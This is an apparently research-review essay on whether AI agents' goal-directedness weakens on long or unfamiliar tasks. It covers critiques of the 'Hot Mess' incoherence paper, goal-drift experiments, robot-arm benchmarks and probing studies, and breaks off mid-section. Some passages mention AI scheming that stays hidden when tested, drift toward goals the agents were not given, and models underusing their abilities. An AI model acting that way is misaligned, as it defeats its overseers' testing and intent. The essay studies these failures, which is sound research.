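*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the researchers could have honestly reported a result about task length. It objects to the word "incoherence" and to the lessons they drew for advanced AI. A model with almost no error, nearly all of it variance, would score close to 1 for incoherence, but the score doesn't show whether the model could pursue a goal against human interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. The essay also points out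 that most useful properties, including the ability to write grammatical English, are extremely rare among possible systems, and that training is designed to find them.

One of the paper's authors replied that the extreme rarity of such properties was his point, because each one takes work to instill. He accepted the example of the broken model. He argued that if the nearly perfect model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would differ between copies of the model and over time, which would be a much better situation. AI companies already work hard to reduce how often their models fail, and he was asking what the remaining failures will look like.

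His argument has some force. If a model had strong general skills and a settled wrong goal, it would usually know the best move for that goal and make it every time, much as the CoinRun agent generally ran past the displaced coin. High variance is therefore some evidence against this kind of goal misgeneralization, but not strong evidence, because variance depends on what the experimenter records. For example, a mouse that always ends up in the wrong corner, but by a different route each time, is inconsistent if we score its moves and consistent if we score where it ends up.

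The same author argued that an AI's scheming against its developers would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome they didn't want. But if the AI behaved well whenever it was tested, its scheming wouldn't appear in the measured errors.

Graham and colleagues make a more technical objection, which applies mainly to the results on model size. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller one gives the same wrong answer every time on five questions and is right eight times out of ten on the others. It gives 60 wrong answers, and 10 of them differ from its usual answer to the question, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or about 0.17. The larger one gives the same wrong answer every time on one question and is right nine times out of ten on the rest. It gives 19 wrong answers, and 9 of them differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence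 is 9/19, or about 0.47. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, yet its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high. Questions that a model always gets wrong lower its score, and larger models have fewer of them.

They then scored the same data with four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA. The claim that larger models are more incoherent thus seems to depend on how incoherence is measured.

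This objection doesn't explain the result for reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, so the effect that Graham and colleagues identified should have lowered error-incoherence on those questions, but error-incoherence rose. Accuracy also can't explain the difference between long and short attempts at the same question, because it was about the same for both.

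The link between longer reasoning and less consistent answers might still be an effect of the questions. As another LessWrong critic pointed out, a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one could plausibly lead to any of them. Any model would then be less consistent when it reasoned longer. A model might also reason longer on some attempts because it is already confused.

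Some inconsistency may not be a failure. Graham and colleagues distinguish failure from ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings, and from indifference, where a model has no preference but must choose. Either could explain some of the variation in answers to safety questions.

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues replaced the term "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" to make clear that they measure only whether errors agree across attempts. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent and calls the finding about long tasks the most robust. The paper's abstract still says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, but adds that the direction of the effect depends on the experiment.

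### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the analysis by reasoning length in published work on models released in 2026. Several studies have measured how consistent newer models are, but most report the amount of variation rather than its share of the error.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) ran coding agents five times on each of a set of software tasks written by experts. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. The standard deviation of scores on the same task was typically 7.3 points for Astra, 13.6 for Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5, though Opus 5.5 got full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Two models of similar ability can therefore differ almost twofold in consistency, which suggests that capability alone doesn't determine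 it.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared five OpenAI coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and found that the most accurate was also the most consistent. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often fail to repeat a success, and that reasoning models have improved less in reliability than in accuracy.

Ambiguous instructions explain only part of this inconsistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that computer-use agents can still behave inconsistently after researchers clarify the task. It attributes this to agents choosing a different plan on each run, with some plans more robust than others.

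Graham and colleagues gave 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. The 16 models took an average of 1.06 positions per question. Models fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, were far less consistent. Answering the questions did not require a long chain of actions, so these results do not rule out growing inconsistency on long tasks.

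Long research projects come closer to what Hägele and colleagues had in mind. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent completed about a quarter of its subtasks on average and beat the baseline on the main one in only 1 of 15 runs. The paper likens the variation between runs to the incoherence Hägele and colleagues describe. But the agent missed the same target in 14 of 15 runs, which looks at least as much like bias.

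The most direct evidence against this view comes from *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), which found that a model asked the same question repeatedly often gives the same wrong answer, especially if it was built for reasoning. But the paper covers only questions where most of a model's answers were wrong. This selection favors consistent mistakes, so the result can't show how common they are overall.

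### What this says about fading

Hägele and colleagues plot how incoherent errors are against length, difficulty or model size, but not against how novel the inputs are, so their results can't show that goal-directedness weakens as inputs move away from the training distribution.

A longer task can also make an agent less consistent without making it less goal-directed. Suppose a mouse chooses correctly at 95% of junctions and can't recover from a wrong turn. It will get through a maze with ten junctions about 60% of the time and one with forty about 13% of the time, even though it is equally goal-directed at each junction in both mazes.

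Error-incoherence would be a poor measure of weakening goal-directedness even if we plotted it against how novel the inputs are. For example, a mouse at a junction might have four possible moves, one of them correct, and spread its mistakes evenly over the other three. We can use squared error to calculate the mouse's error-incoherence as its choices go from mostly right to random.

| Share of correct moves | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
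|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 25% (random) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Variance rises as the mouse becomes less purposeful, but error-incoherence falls because bias rises faster. A mouse that faded towards a default of always going right would end with both variance and error-incoherence at 0. Studies of fading that use this method should therefore plot bias and variance separately.

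### Losing the goal and drifting to another

Inconsistent errors on long tasks can have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong essay, separates agents that lose track of their goal, agents that fail to look for information they need, and agents that understand the situation but have the wrong values. Its author expects the first kind to dominate on long tasks, because information about the goal loses influence as the text the model must consider gets longer. The essay proposes testing this by restating the goal just before the decision and seeing whether the error disappears.

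An agent may also move gradually towards a different goal, which is called goal drift. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. A typical goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the agents received emails and news articles that pressed them to maximize profits. In other runs, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to their goal, then return to cutting emissions. All four models drifted to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal.

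Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the text caused the drift by replacing the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless strings, the agents drifted more the more of these replies there were. The researchers tentatively concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behavior. This is some evidence against the idea that a goal loses influence merely because it is far back in the text.

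If an agent drifts the same way on every run, its errors count as bias, even though its behavior changes over time. For example, the mouse in the maze might set out for the cheese on every run but end up heading for the corner. Its MEG for "go to the cheese" would fall while its MEG for "go to the corner" rose.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In another test, the researchers reversed the agent's instructions after 15 steps. Some models switched to the new goal and others kept the old one, but an agent almost never pursued a mixture of the two.

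## The view that smooth averages hide sudden failures

If we averaged the results of Menon and colleagues' test with reversed instructions over all the models, the typical agent would seem half committed to each goal, but almost no model behaved that way. A smooth decline in goal-directedness could be misleading in the same way. The curve might average runs that went perfectly with runs that failed completely, with failures becoming more common as the inputs become less like the training data.

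### Rules tied to familiar situations

Smooth averages would hide sudden failures if a policy were a collection of rules, each of which works only in situations like those that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, contrasts two kinds of system. In a clean one, one part holds the goal and another works out how to reach it. In a messy one, behavior that looks goal-directed emerges from many heuristics and impulses that different situations trigger.

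Carlsmith links messy goal-directedness to "sphex-ish" behavior, named after *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps. In an often-told story, an experimenter moves a wasp's prey an inch while the wasp is inspecting its burrow. The wasp drags the prey back and inspects the burrow again, every time the experimenter moves it. Slightly unusual inputs can stop a sphex-ish system from serving its apparent goal, while a robust system adjusts. Carlsmith sees a spectrum between the two and places humans somewhere in the middle. He expects even somewhat superhuman AI to stay partly sphex-ish, because local rules are fast and work well where a system learned them. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same rules would work badly for cryptocurrency.

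Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, describes how such rules could form. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), presents "shards" as influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. *Shard Theory*, an overview, gives the example of a small child who reaches for a red lollipop and enjoys it. Whatever computation made the child reach for a bright red disk grows stronger and becomes active again when another is in clear view. A mouse trained in brown mazes might likewise have rules that only brown junctions trigger.

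Neither account implies that failures must be sudden. A shard might respond to a pink disk, but more weakly than to a red one. If every junction triggered its own rule and some of the rules failed, the mouse would make scattered mistakes in every run. Runs would either work or break as a whole only if a few rules controlled each entire run.

### Two agents with the same average

In the earlier corridor example, the agent starts 10 cells from its goal. A steady agent steps toward the goal 80% of the time in every episode. A mixed agent always steps toward the goal in 60% of its episodes and moves at random in the other 40%, so it also averages 80%. But the steady agent reaches the goal within 15 steps in 46% of episodes, and the mixed agent does so in 60%.

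The table compares the two kinds of agent as their average falls. For the mixed agent, a lower average means a larger share of random episodes.

| Average share of correct steps | Success within 15 steps, steady | Success within 15 steps, mixed | MEG per step, steady (nats) | MEG per step, mixed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
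| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The MEG figures for the mixed agent come from scoring its perfect and random episodes separately and then averaging. Pooling all its steps before finding the best β would hide the difference between it and the steady agent, because both would score 0.19 at an average of 0.8.

The mixed agent's success and MEG both fall linearly as its share of correct steps falls, because each is a weighted average of the same two kinds of episode. The steady agent's measures follow curves. An experimenter who has only the averages of several measures can therefore look for this linear relationship.

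The two agents are easier to tell apart in single episodes. The steady agent gets seven to nine of the first ten steps right in 77% of episodes, while the mixed agent does so in only 7%. The mixed agent gets all ten right in 60% of episodes and six or fewer right in 33%, so a histogram of correct steps per episode has two humps. A simpler check is to look at the step after a mistake. The steady agent still gets that step right 80% of the time, but the mixed agent gets it right only half the time, because it makes mistakes only in its random episodes.

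Recording only success or failure can't show whether a smooth average hides sudden failures, because a histogram of the results has just two bars for any agent. The experimenter needs a graded measure, such as the share of correct moves in each run.

The mixing can also happen between mazes or between agents. The mouse might solve some green mazes perfectly and get lost in others, or training might produce some mice that cope with green mazes and some that don't. To find out, an experimenter would run one trained agent many times in one maze, then compare mazes, then compare agents trained from different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and other chance events in training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of variation between agents, in which the average return is about −425 but most agents get about −450 and a few get −250.

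### How a metric can create a sharp change

Averaging can make sudden failures look gradual, and the choice of metric can make gradual changes look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines reports that language models suddenly gain abilities once they are large enough. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, so that the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, p⁵ rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

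"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the share of fully correct answers to arithmetic problems jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by roughly how many tokens were wrong, improvement was smooth. The paper also reports that more than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both of which score each answer as all or nothing.

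Reaching the cheese also requires a long series of good moves, so success rate can exaggerate how suddenly an agent fails. But not every jump disappears with a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two sets of exam questions over the course of training, and found a tipping point even in the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the choice of metric explains every jump.

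Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation in which both sides are partly right. They trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of networks that could do the longer sums and one of networks that mostly couldn't. As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped but the average rose more smoothly, because a growing share of networks succeeded. The clusters remained when they used a continuous measure of error instead of the share of fully correct answers.

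Their horizontal axis is network size, not distance from training. But 40-digit sums are a distribution shift, and at these sizes few of the networks performed close to the average.

### Robot arms that repeat familiar movements

Many recent tests of how trained agents fail use robot arms. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes.

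*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and ran 50 episodes per task. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard test fell to 0% under some changes. When the researchers moved the target object further from its usual place, success for OpenVLA and π0 fell sharply to zero beyond about 0.2 units. A stronger model, π0.5, kept succeeding until about 0.4 units. The arm often reached for the object's usual position, and it grasped at empty air when the object was gone.

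These curves look abrupt, but they plot success, not aiming error. A gripper can miss by a little and still pick up a bottle, so its success would drop sharply once the error exceeded that margin, even if its aim worsened smoothly.

Some of the results also came from a bug. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) reports that the released code gave the robot the original instruction even in tests that were supposed to change it, while scoring the robot on the new task. The maintainers have acknowledged the problem. It doesn't affect the tests that only moved objects, and the drop there is real. With the corrected code, π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 99% of standard episodes, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 9% to 47% when objects swapped places. GR00T-N1.7, another model, succeeded in 0% to 2% of episodes after a swap.

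In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether behavior changes gradually. They trained a real robot arm to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 positions, and then slowly moved the cup away from those positions. The arm repeated one of its training movements almost exactly, whereas a policy that generalized should blend neighboring movements, and do so less well as the cup moved further away. Their similarity score, which is 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two nearest demonstrations and 1 for a perfect copy, stayed close to 1. When the cameras showed a picture of a cat or a dog, the arm still performed a trained movement, and for very unfamiliar images it seemed to default to one or two of them.

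This is good evidence of context-triggered rules, because the score measures the movement itself and not whether the grasp succeeded. But the network had high capacity and was trained on very little data, and He et al. suggest that policies trained on much more data may generalize.

Larger models seem to adjust their movements, within limits. Chen, Hou and colleagues labeled 381 episodes in which π0.5 faced altered instructions or scenes. In 69% of them the arm performed a familiar task, usually the original one and sometimes another from training. It did roughly what the change required in 27% and moved incoherently in only 4%. When they moved the target 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When they replaced the target with a different object and moved that object 10 cm, the arm followed the wrong object in all nine trials and picked it up competently.

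So these robots often switch from one behavior to another, but seldom to aimless movement like the mixed agent's random episodes. They would seem to have lost their purpose if scored on the requested task, but most would seem to have kept it if scored on the familiar one.

Policies don't always repeat trained movements when their inputs change. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives the positions of the objects it detects. When its developers gave it false positions in an unchanged scene, it went to those positions and failed, although repeating a trained movement would have worked. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor to Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, is more cautious than the original about interpreting movements that stay the same when the scene changes. It notes that such observations "do not by themselves establish memorization".

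### What the averages contain

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average over different kinds of change can hide large differences between them. π0's success rate fell from 94% on the standard test to 80% when the lighting changed, 16% when the camera moved and 7% when the arm started in a different pose.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. It tested seven models over 93,800 episodes with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. With irrelevant clauses added to the instruction, the models kept 48.5% of their normal success rate on average, but none was near that figure. Two almost always failed even with one added clause, and the other five kept roughly 60% to 73%. As motion blur grew stronger, π0.5 kept 67%, then 36%, then 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% throughout. Longer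 delays in the arm's movements, by contrast, made all seven models worse.

Pooling such different curves can produce a smooth one. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that its model's success on LIBERO-Plus fell steadily from 90.5% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the hardest, but the drop in success from camera noise was concentrated in three types. The model attempted each of the 10,030 tasks only once, so the results can't show whether it always fails on certain tasks or sometimes fails on all of them.

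*Mulligan* (2026) comes closest to testing whether unfamiliar situations increase the number of positions where a policy fails or lower its success everywhere. The paper reports running one robot policy 50 times from each of 80 starting positions, with an overall success rate of 86%. From most positions the policy succeeded in all or nearly all its attempts, and from a few it mostly failed. If it had the same 86% chance everywhere, almost every position would score between 76% and 96%, and a perfect 50 out of 50 would be extremely rare. The average therefore mixes situations the policy has mastered with a few it hasn't. However, all 80 positions lay within the range it had trained on, so the experiment shows that an average can hide this structure, but not how success changes in unfamiliar situations.

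Successful episodes also show evidence of gradual decline, because a policy that either worked or broke would move normally whenever it succeeded. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) compared the successful movements of three robot models with and without disturbances to the camera, the robot, the sensors and other parts of the task. Some disturbances changed these movements substantially, depending on the model. When the camera moved, π0.5 and VLANeXt often had similar success rates, but the quality of π0.5's successful movements had declined much more.

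## Whether the agent is losing ability or purpose

A robot arm that still finishes its task but moves worse after a camera shift may have lost some of its skill, or it may be aiming less steadily at its goal. Its success rate would look the same in either case. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failure therefore doesn't show that the capability is missing, because the model may not have tried. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to estimate how well the agent would do if it did try.

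### Comparing an agent with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues build that estimate into the score they propose in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return from full use of abilities − random return)

All three returns are averages over many episodes. The random return is what an agent earns by picking its actions at random. The return from full use of abilities is the best average that any policy with the agent's relevant abilities could earn. A score below 0 means the agent does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenter underestimated its abilities.

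Suppose an agent has to pick the taller of two blocks, 9 cm and 8 cm high, and its return is the height of the block it picks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If it reads each block once, the difference between the readings averages 1 cm with a standard deviation of about 1.2 cm, so the agent picks the taller block about 80% of the time. If it averages nine readings of each block, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.4 cm, and the agent picks the taller block more than 99% of the time.

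The average returns are 8.5 cm for guessing, 8.797 cm with one reading and 8.994 cm with nine. Suppose an agent takes nine readings when its only job is to report a block's height, but one reading per block when it has to choose between them. Its goal-directedness is (8.797 − 8.5) / (8.994 − 8.5), or 0.60. A second agent can't average numbers, so it can't do better than one reading per block. It picks the taller block as often as the first agent but scores 1.

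The score becomes unreliable when an agent has almost no ability left. If full use of its abilities would earn only 0.05 cm more than guessing, an error of 0.02 cm in the measured return changes the score by 0.4. At the far end of a degradation curve, an agent that can barely navigate could therefore get almost any score.

### Building towers out of blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all much weaker than today's best. The models acted in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

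- Information gathering: measure the blocks, then build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible.
- Plan and execute: divide the blocks in the same way, but also build the towers move by move. The environment sometimes replaces the model's action with a random one or shows it a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
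- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it on the parts of each task separately. For the two-block tower, the part was estimating the height of one block. They recorded the model's errors and then ran 10,000 simulations. Each simulation took the true heights from a real run, added errors drawn from the model's estimates, picked the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights, and summed their true heights. The average sum was the estimated return if the model fully used its abilities. For dividing the blocks into two towers, the parts were listing possible arrangements, working out the heights in each, and choosing the best.

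Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring, although the margin of error was too wide to be sure. The models usually took too few measurements. Every model measured a block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

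These scores rank the models differently than performance does. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 1 on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the larger task, so their scores were lower. The order of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

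Language models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, which might explain why they measured badly in the middle of a larger task. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the one in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they organized the work themselves, so length was not the whole explanation, though it did seem to matter for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers did not run this check on the GPT or Claude models.

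The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small part of a task than on the whole. If it is equally careless with both, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. And if the model doesn't see how the parts fit together, its poor planning will look like weak purpose. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach but needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

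### Stopping early

More recent agents show the same gap between ability and use on much longer tasks. *SkillHorizon* (2026) combines shorter skills into long tasks, such as processing a large set of documents. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 78.6% of tasks in the 64K size class and 8.1% in the 1M class. When it gave an unsuccessful final answer, it typically had 18.1% of its allowance left on the 64K tasks and 96.1% left on the 1M tasks.

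In one document task, a GPT model stopped after 11 of 81 required pages, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The software had not yet condensed the conversation, so lost context can't explain why the model stopped. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 18% to 84% when the experimenters ran it in different agent software. The model evidently had much more ability than it showed in the first setup, although the second may also have helped with the tasks.

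Stopping early is less clearly a sign that an agent lacks purpose. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite handed in a file of 49 answers and marked the job complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens of its budget left. The paper treats managing a budget as an ability that some agents lack. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) tested models on exams whose questions were worth different numbers of points. The correlation between a question's value and the effort spent on it was between 0.00 and 0.11. In the longest exams, the correlation between a question's position and effort was −0.48, so later questions got less effort. A model that allocates effort this badly may put little into a task even if its tendency to pursue that task is no weaker. Whether we call this a missing skill or a weak purpose depends partly on which abilities we choose to count.

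The same question was central to a 2025 debate about puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models reasoned at greater length as puzzles got harder, but only up to a point. Beyond it they reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs and each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

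Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models understood the puzzle but chose not to write out thousands of moves. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. But writing the program and carrying out the moves are different abilities. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. The models failed partly because they chose to stop and partly because they lacked the ability to carry out the moves.

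Models do not always do less when they are failing. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people's and reasoning models' attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones, as if they had given up, while the models' failed attempts were longer and contained more expressions of doubt. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the comparison is between models, not between repeated attempts by one model.

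Prompts give the clearest evidence that performance can fall while ability stays the same, because a change of wording doesn't alter what a model can do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put a short preface before unchanged tasks. When the preface called the task meaningless, or too difficult to be worth the effort, all five models they tested wrote shorter answers, which another model rated lower for effort and quality. Everitt and colleagues found much the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed. These prompts arguably change what the model has been asked to do, though, so the results don't show that its purpose weakens when its instructions stay the same and its surroundings become unfamiliar.

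### Reading the map inside a model

So far, the estimates of ability come from behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through text grids with six densities of walls. The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids. A wrong move could mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that it was pursuing it with a faulty picture of the grid.

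The researchers studied how the model represented the grid by training probes, small networks that predict some fact from the internal activity of a larger one. One probe received the activity from just before the model began to reason, along with a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right about 70% of the time. The resulting map was coarse. The predicted goal position was, on average, less than two cells off even in the largest grids, but the map often missed walls.

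Another probe tested for plans in the model's internal activity. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from the activity after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the first five moves all correctly 7.3% of the time from the activity before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activity therefore contained some information about the model's moves several steps ahead.

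Arghal and colleagues then checked each wrong move against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been optimal if the map had been accurate. The table shows the figures for each wall density above zero. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Wall density | Wrong moves, share of all moves | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map | Wrong moves that don't fit it, share of all moves |
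|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 88.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 82.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 12.7% | 49.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.8 | 15.6% | 47.8% | 8.1% |
| 1.0 | 33.4% | 37.4% | 20.9% |

In sparse grids, nearly all the errors look like sensible moves on an inaccurate map. In mazes, about a fifth of all moves are errors that the map doesn't explain. This may not mean the agent's purpose is weakening, because the probe is poor at finding walls and its map is probably least reliable in mazes. However, some of the errors that do fit the map will fit by luck. If only one move in four is best, a map unrelated to the model's choices would still fit about a quarter of its wrong moves, so the 37.4% match rate is not far above chance.

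It is also uncertain how much the model relies on this map. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing it at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while replacing it at every layer always did. The information the probe reads from one layer is therefore not enough by itself to steer the model.

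In another test, the model strayed from its goal even though its ability was clearly intact. When a door blocked the way and the model needed a key, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks more like a weak pull towards a second goal than a weakening of goal-directedness.

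We can measure how often an agent goes wrong from its behavior alone, and a probe lets us also estimate what information the agent had. Suppose a mouse makes more wrong turns in unfamiliar mazes. If a probe can no longer find the cheese's position in the mouse's network, the mouse has probably lost the ability to locate the cheese. If the position is still there but affects the mouse's moves less and less, the mouse can still locate the cheese, and something is failing between seeing it and acting. The second result would be much better evidence that the mouse is losing its purpose.

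### Which goal to test

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either behavior or probes can determine which goal an agent has. Besides the maze without cheese, they describe two mice that compete for one piece. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and an observer can't tell which without knowing how it reasons about the other mouse. They also point out that part of a goal may lie outside the agent, so a mouse that represents only "something yellow" may still be looking for cheese.

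They tested probing with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given a network's weights could not tell which task it had learned. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that they share no common sign of it. But recognizing a goal from the weights of many separately trained networks is harder than reading the activity of a single network, as Arghal and colleagues did. However, their probe found the position of the goal square, which any competent agent would need to know. This does not show that the model was pursuing that square.

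The choice of goal also affects the block experiments. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing an agent with its own abilities could, in theory, deal with some of their odder examples, such as a stone that craves cheese but can't move, but the experimenter still has to name the goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that companies may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once might be consistently pursuing brevity.

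A claim that goal-directedness is fading doesn't require a full account of what the agent wants, because it only compares the agent's behavior in familiar mazes with its behavior in stranger ones. An experimenter can list the intended goal and its likely rivals in advance, then build mazes where those goals would lead to different moves, for example by placing the cheese away from its usual corner and a yellow block away from the cheese. If the agent's behavior fits every goal on the list less well as the mazes become stranger, it has not simply switched to one of them. A critic can always propose another goal, but to pass Dennett's test that goal must predict the mouse's moves in new mazes, which a goal invented afterwards to fit each path would not do.

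Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. Their objection is strongest when an agent's surroundings are very unfamiliar, because goals that coincided in training may diverge there in ways nobody thought to list.

### What fading with ability intact would look like

The AI safety forum question *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* starts from a conjecture, based on remarks by the researcher Paul Christiano, that an agent too far from its training to pursue the intended goal won't act intelligently either. One reply gave goal misgeneralization as a counterexample. Another said that the abstractions an agent's goal depends on might fail sooner than those its skills depend on. In goal misgeneralization, however, the agent has a different goal, whereas an agent whose goal faded would keep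 its skills but have no strong goal.

The table shows how one could recognize this. At each level of maze strangeness, two invented mice have the same success rate. A mouse moving at random succeeds 10% of the time. The experimenter separately estimates how often each of the two would succeed if it used its abilities fully.

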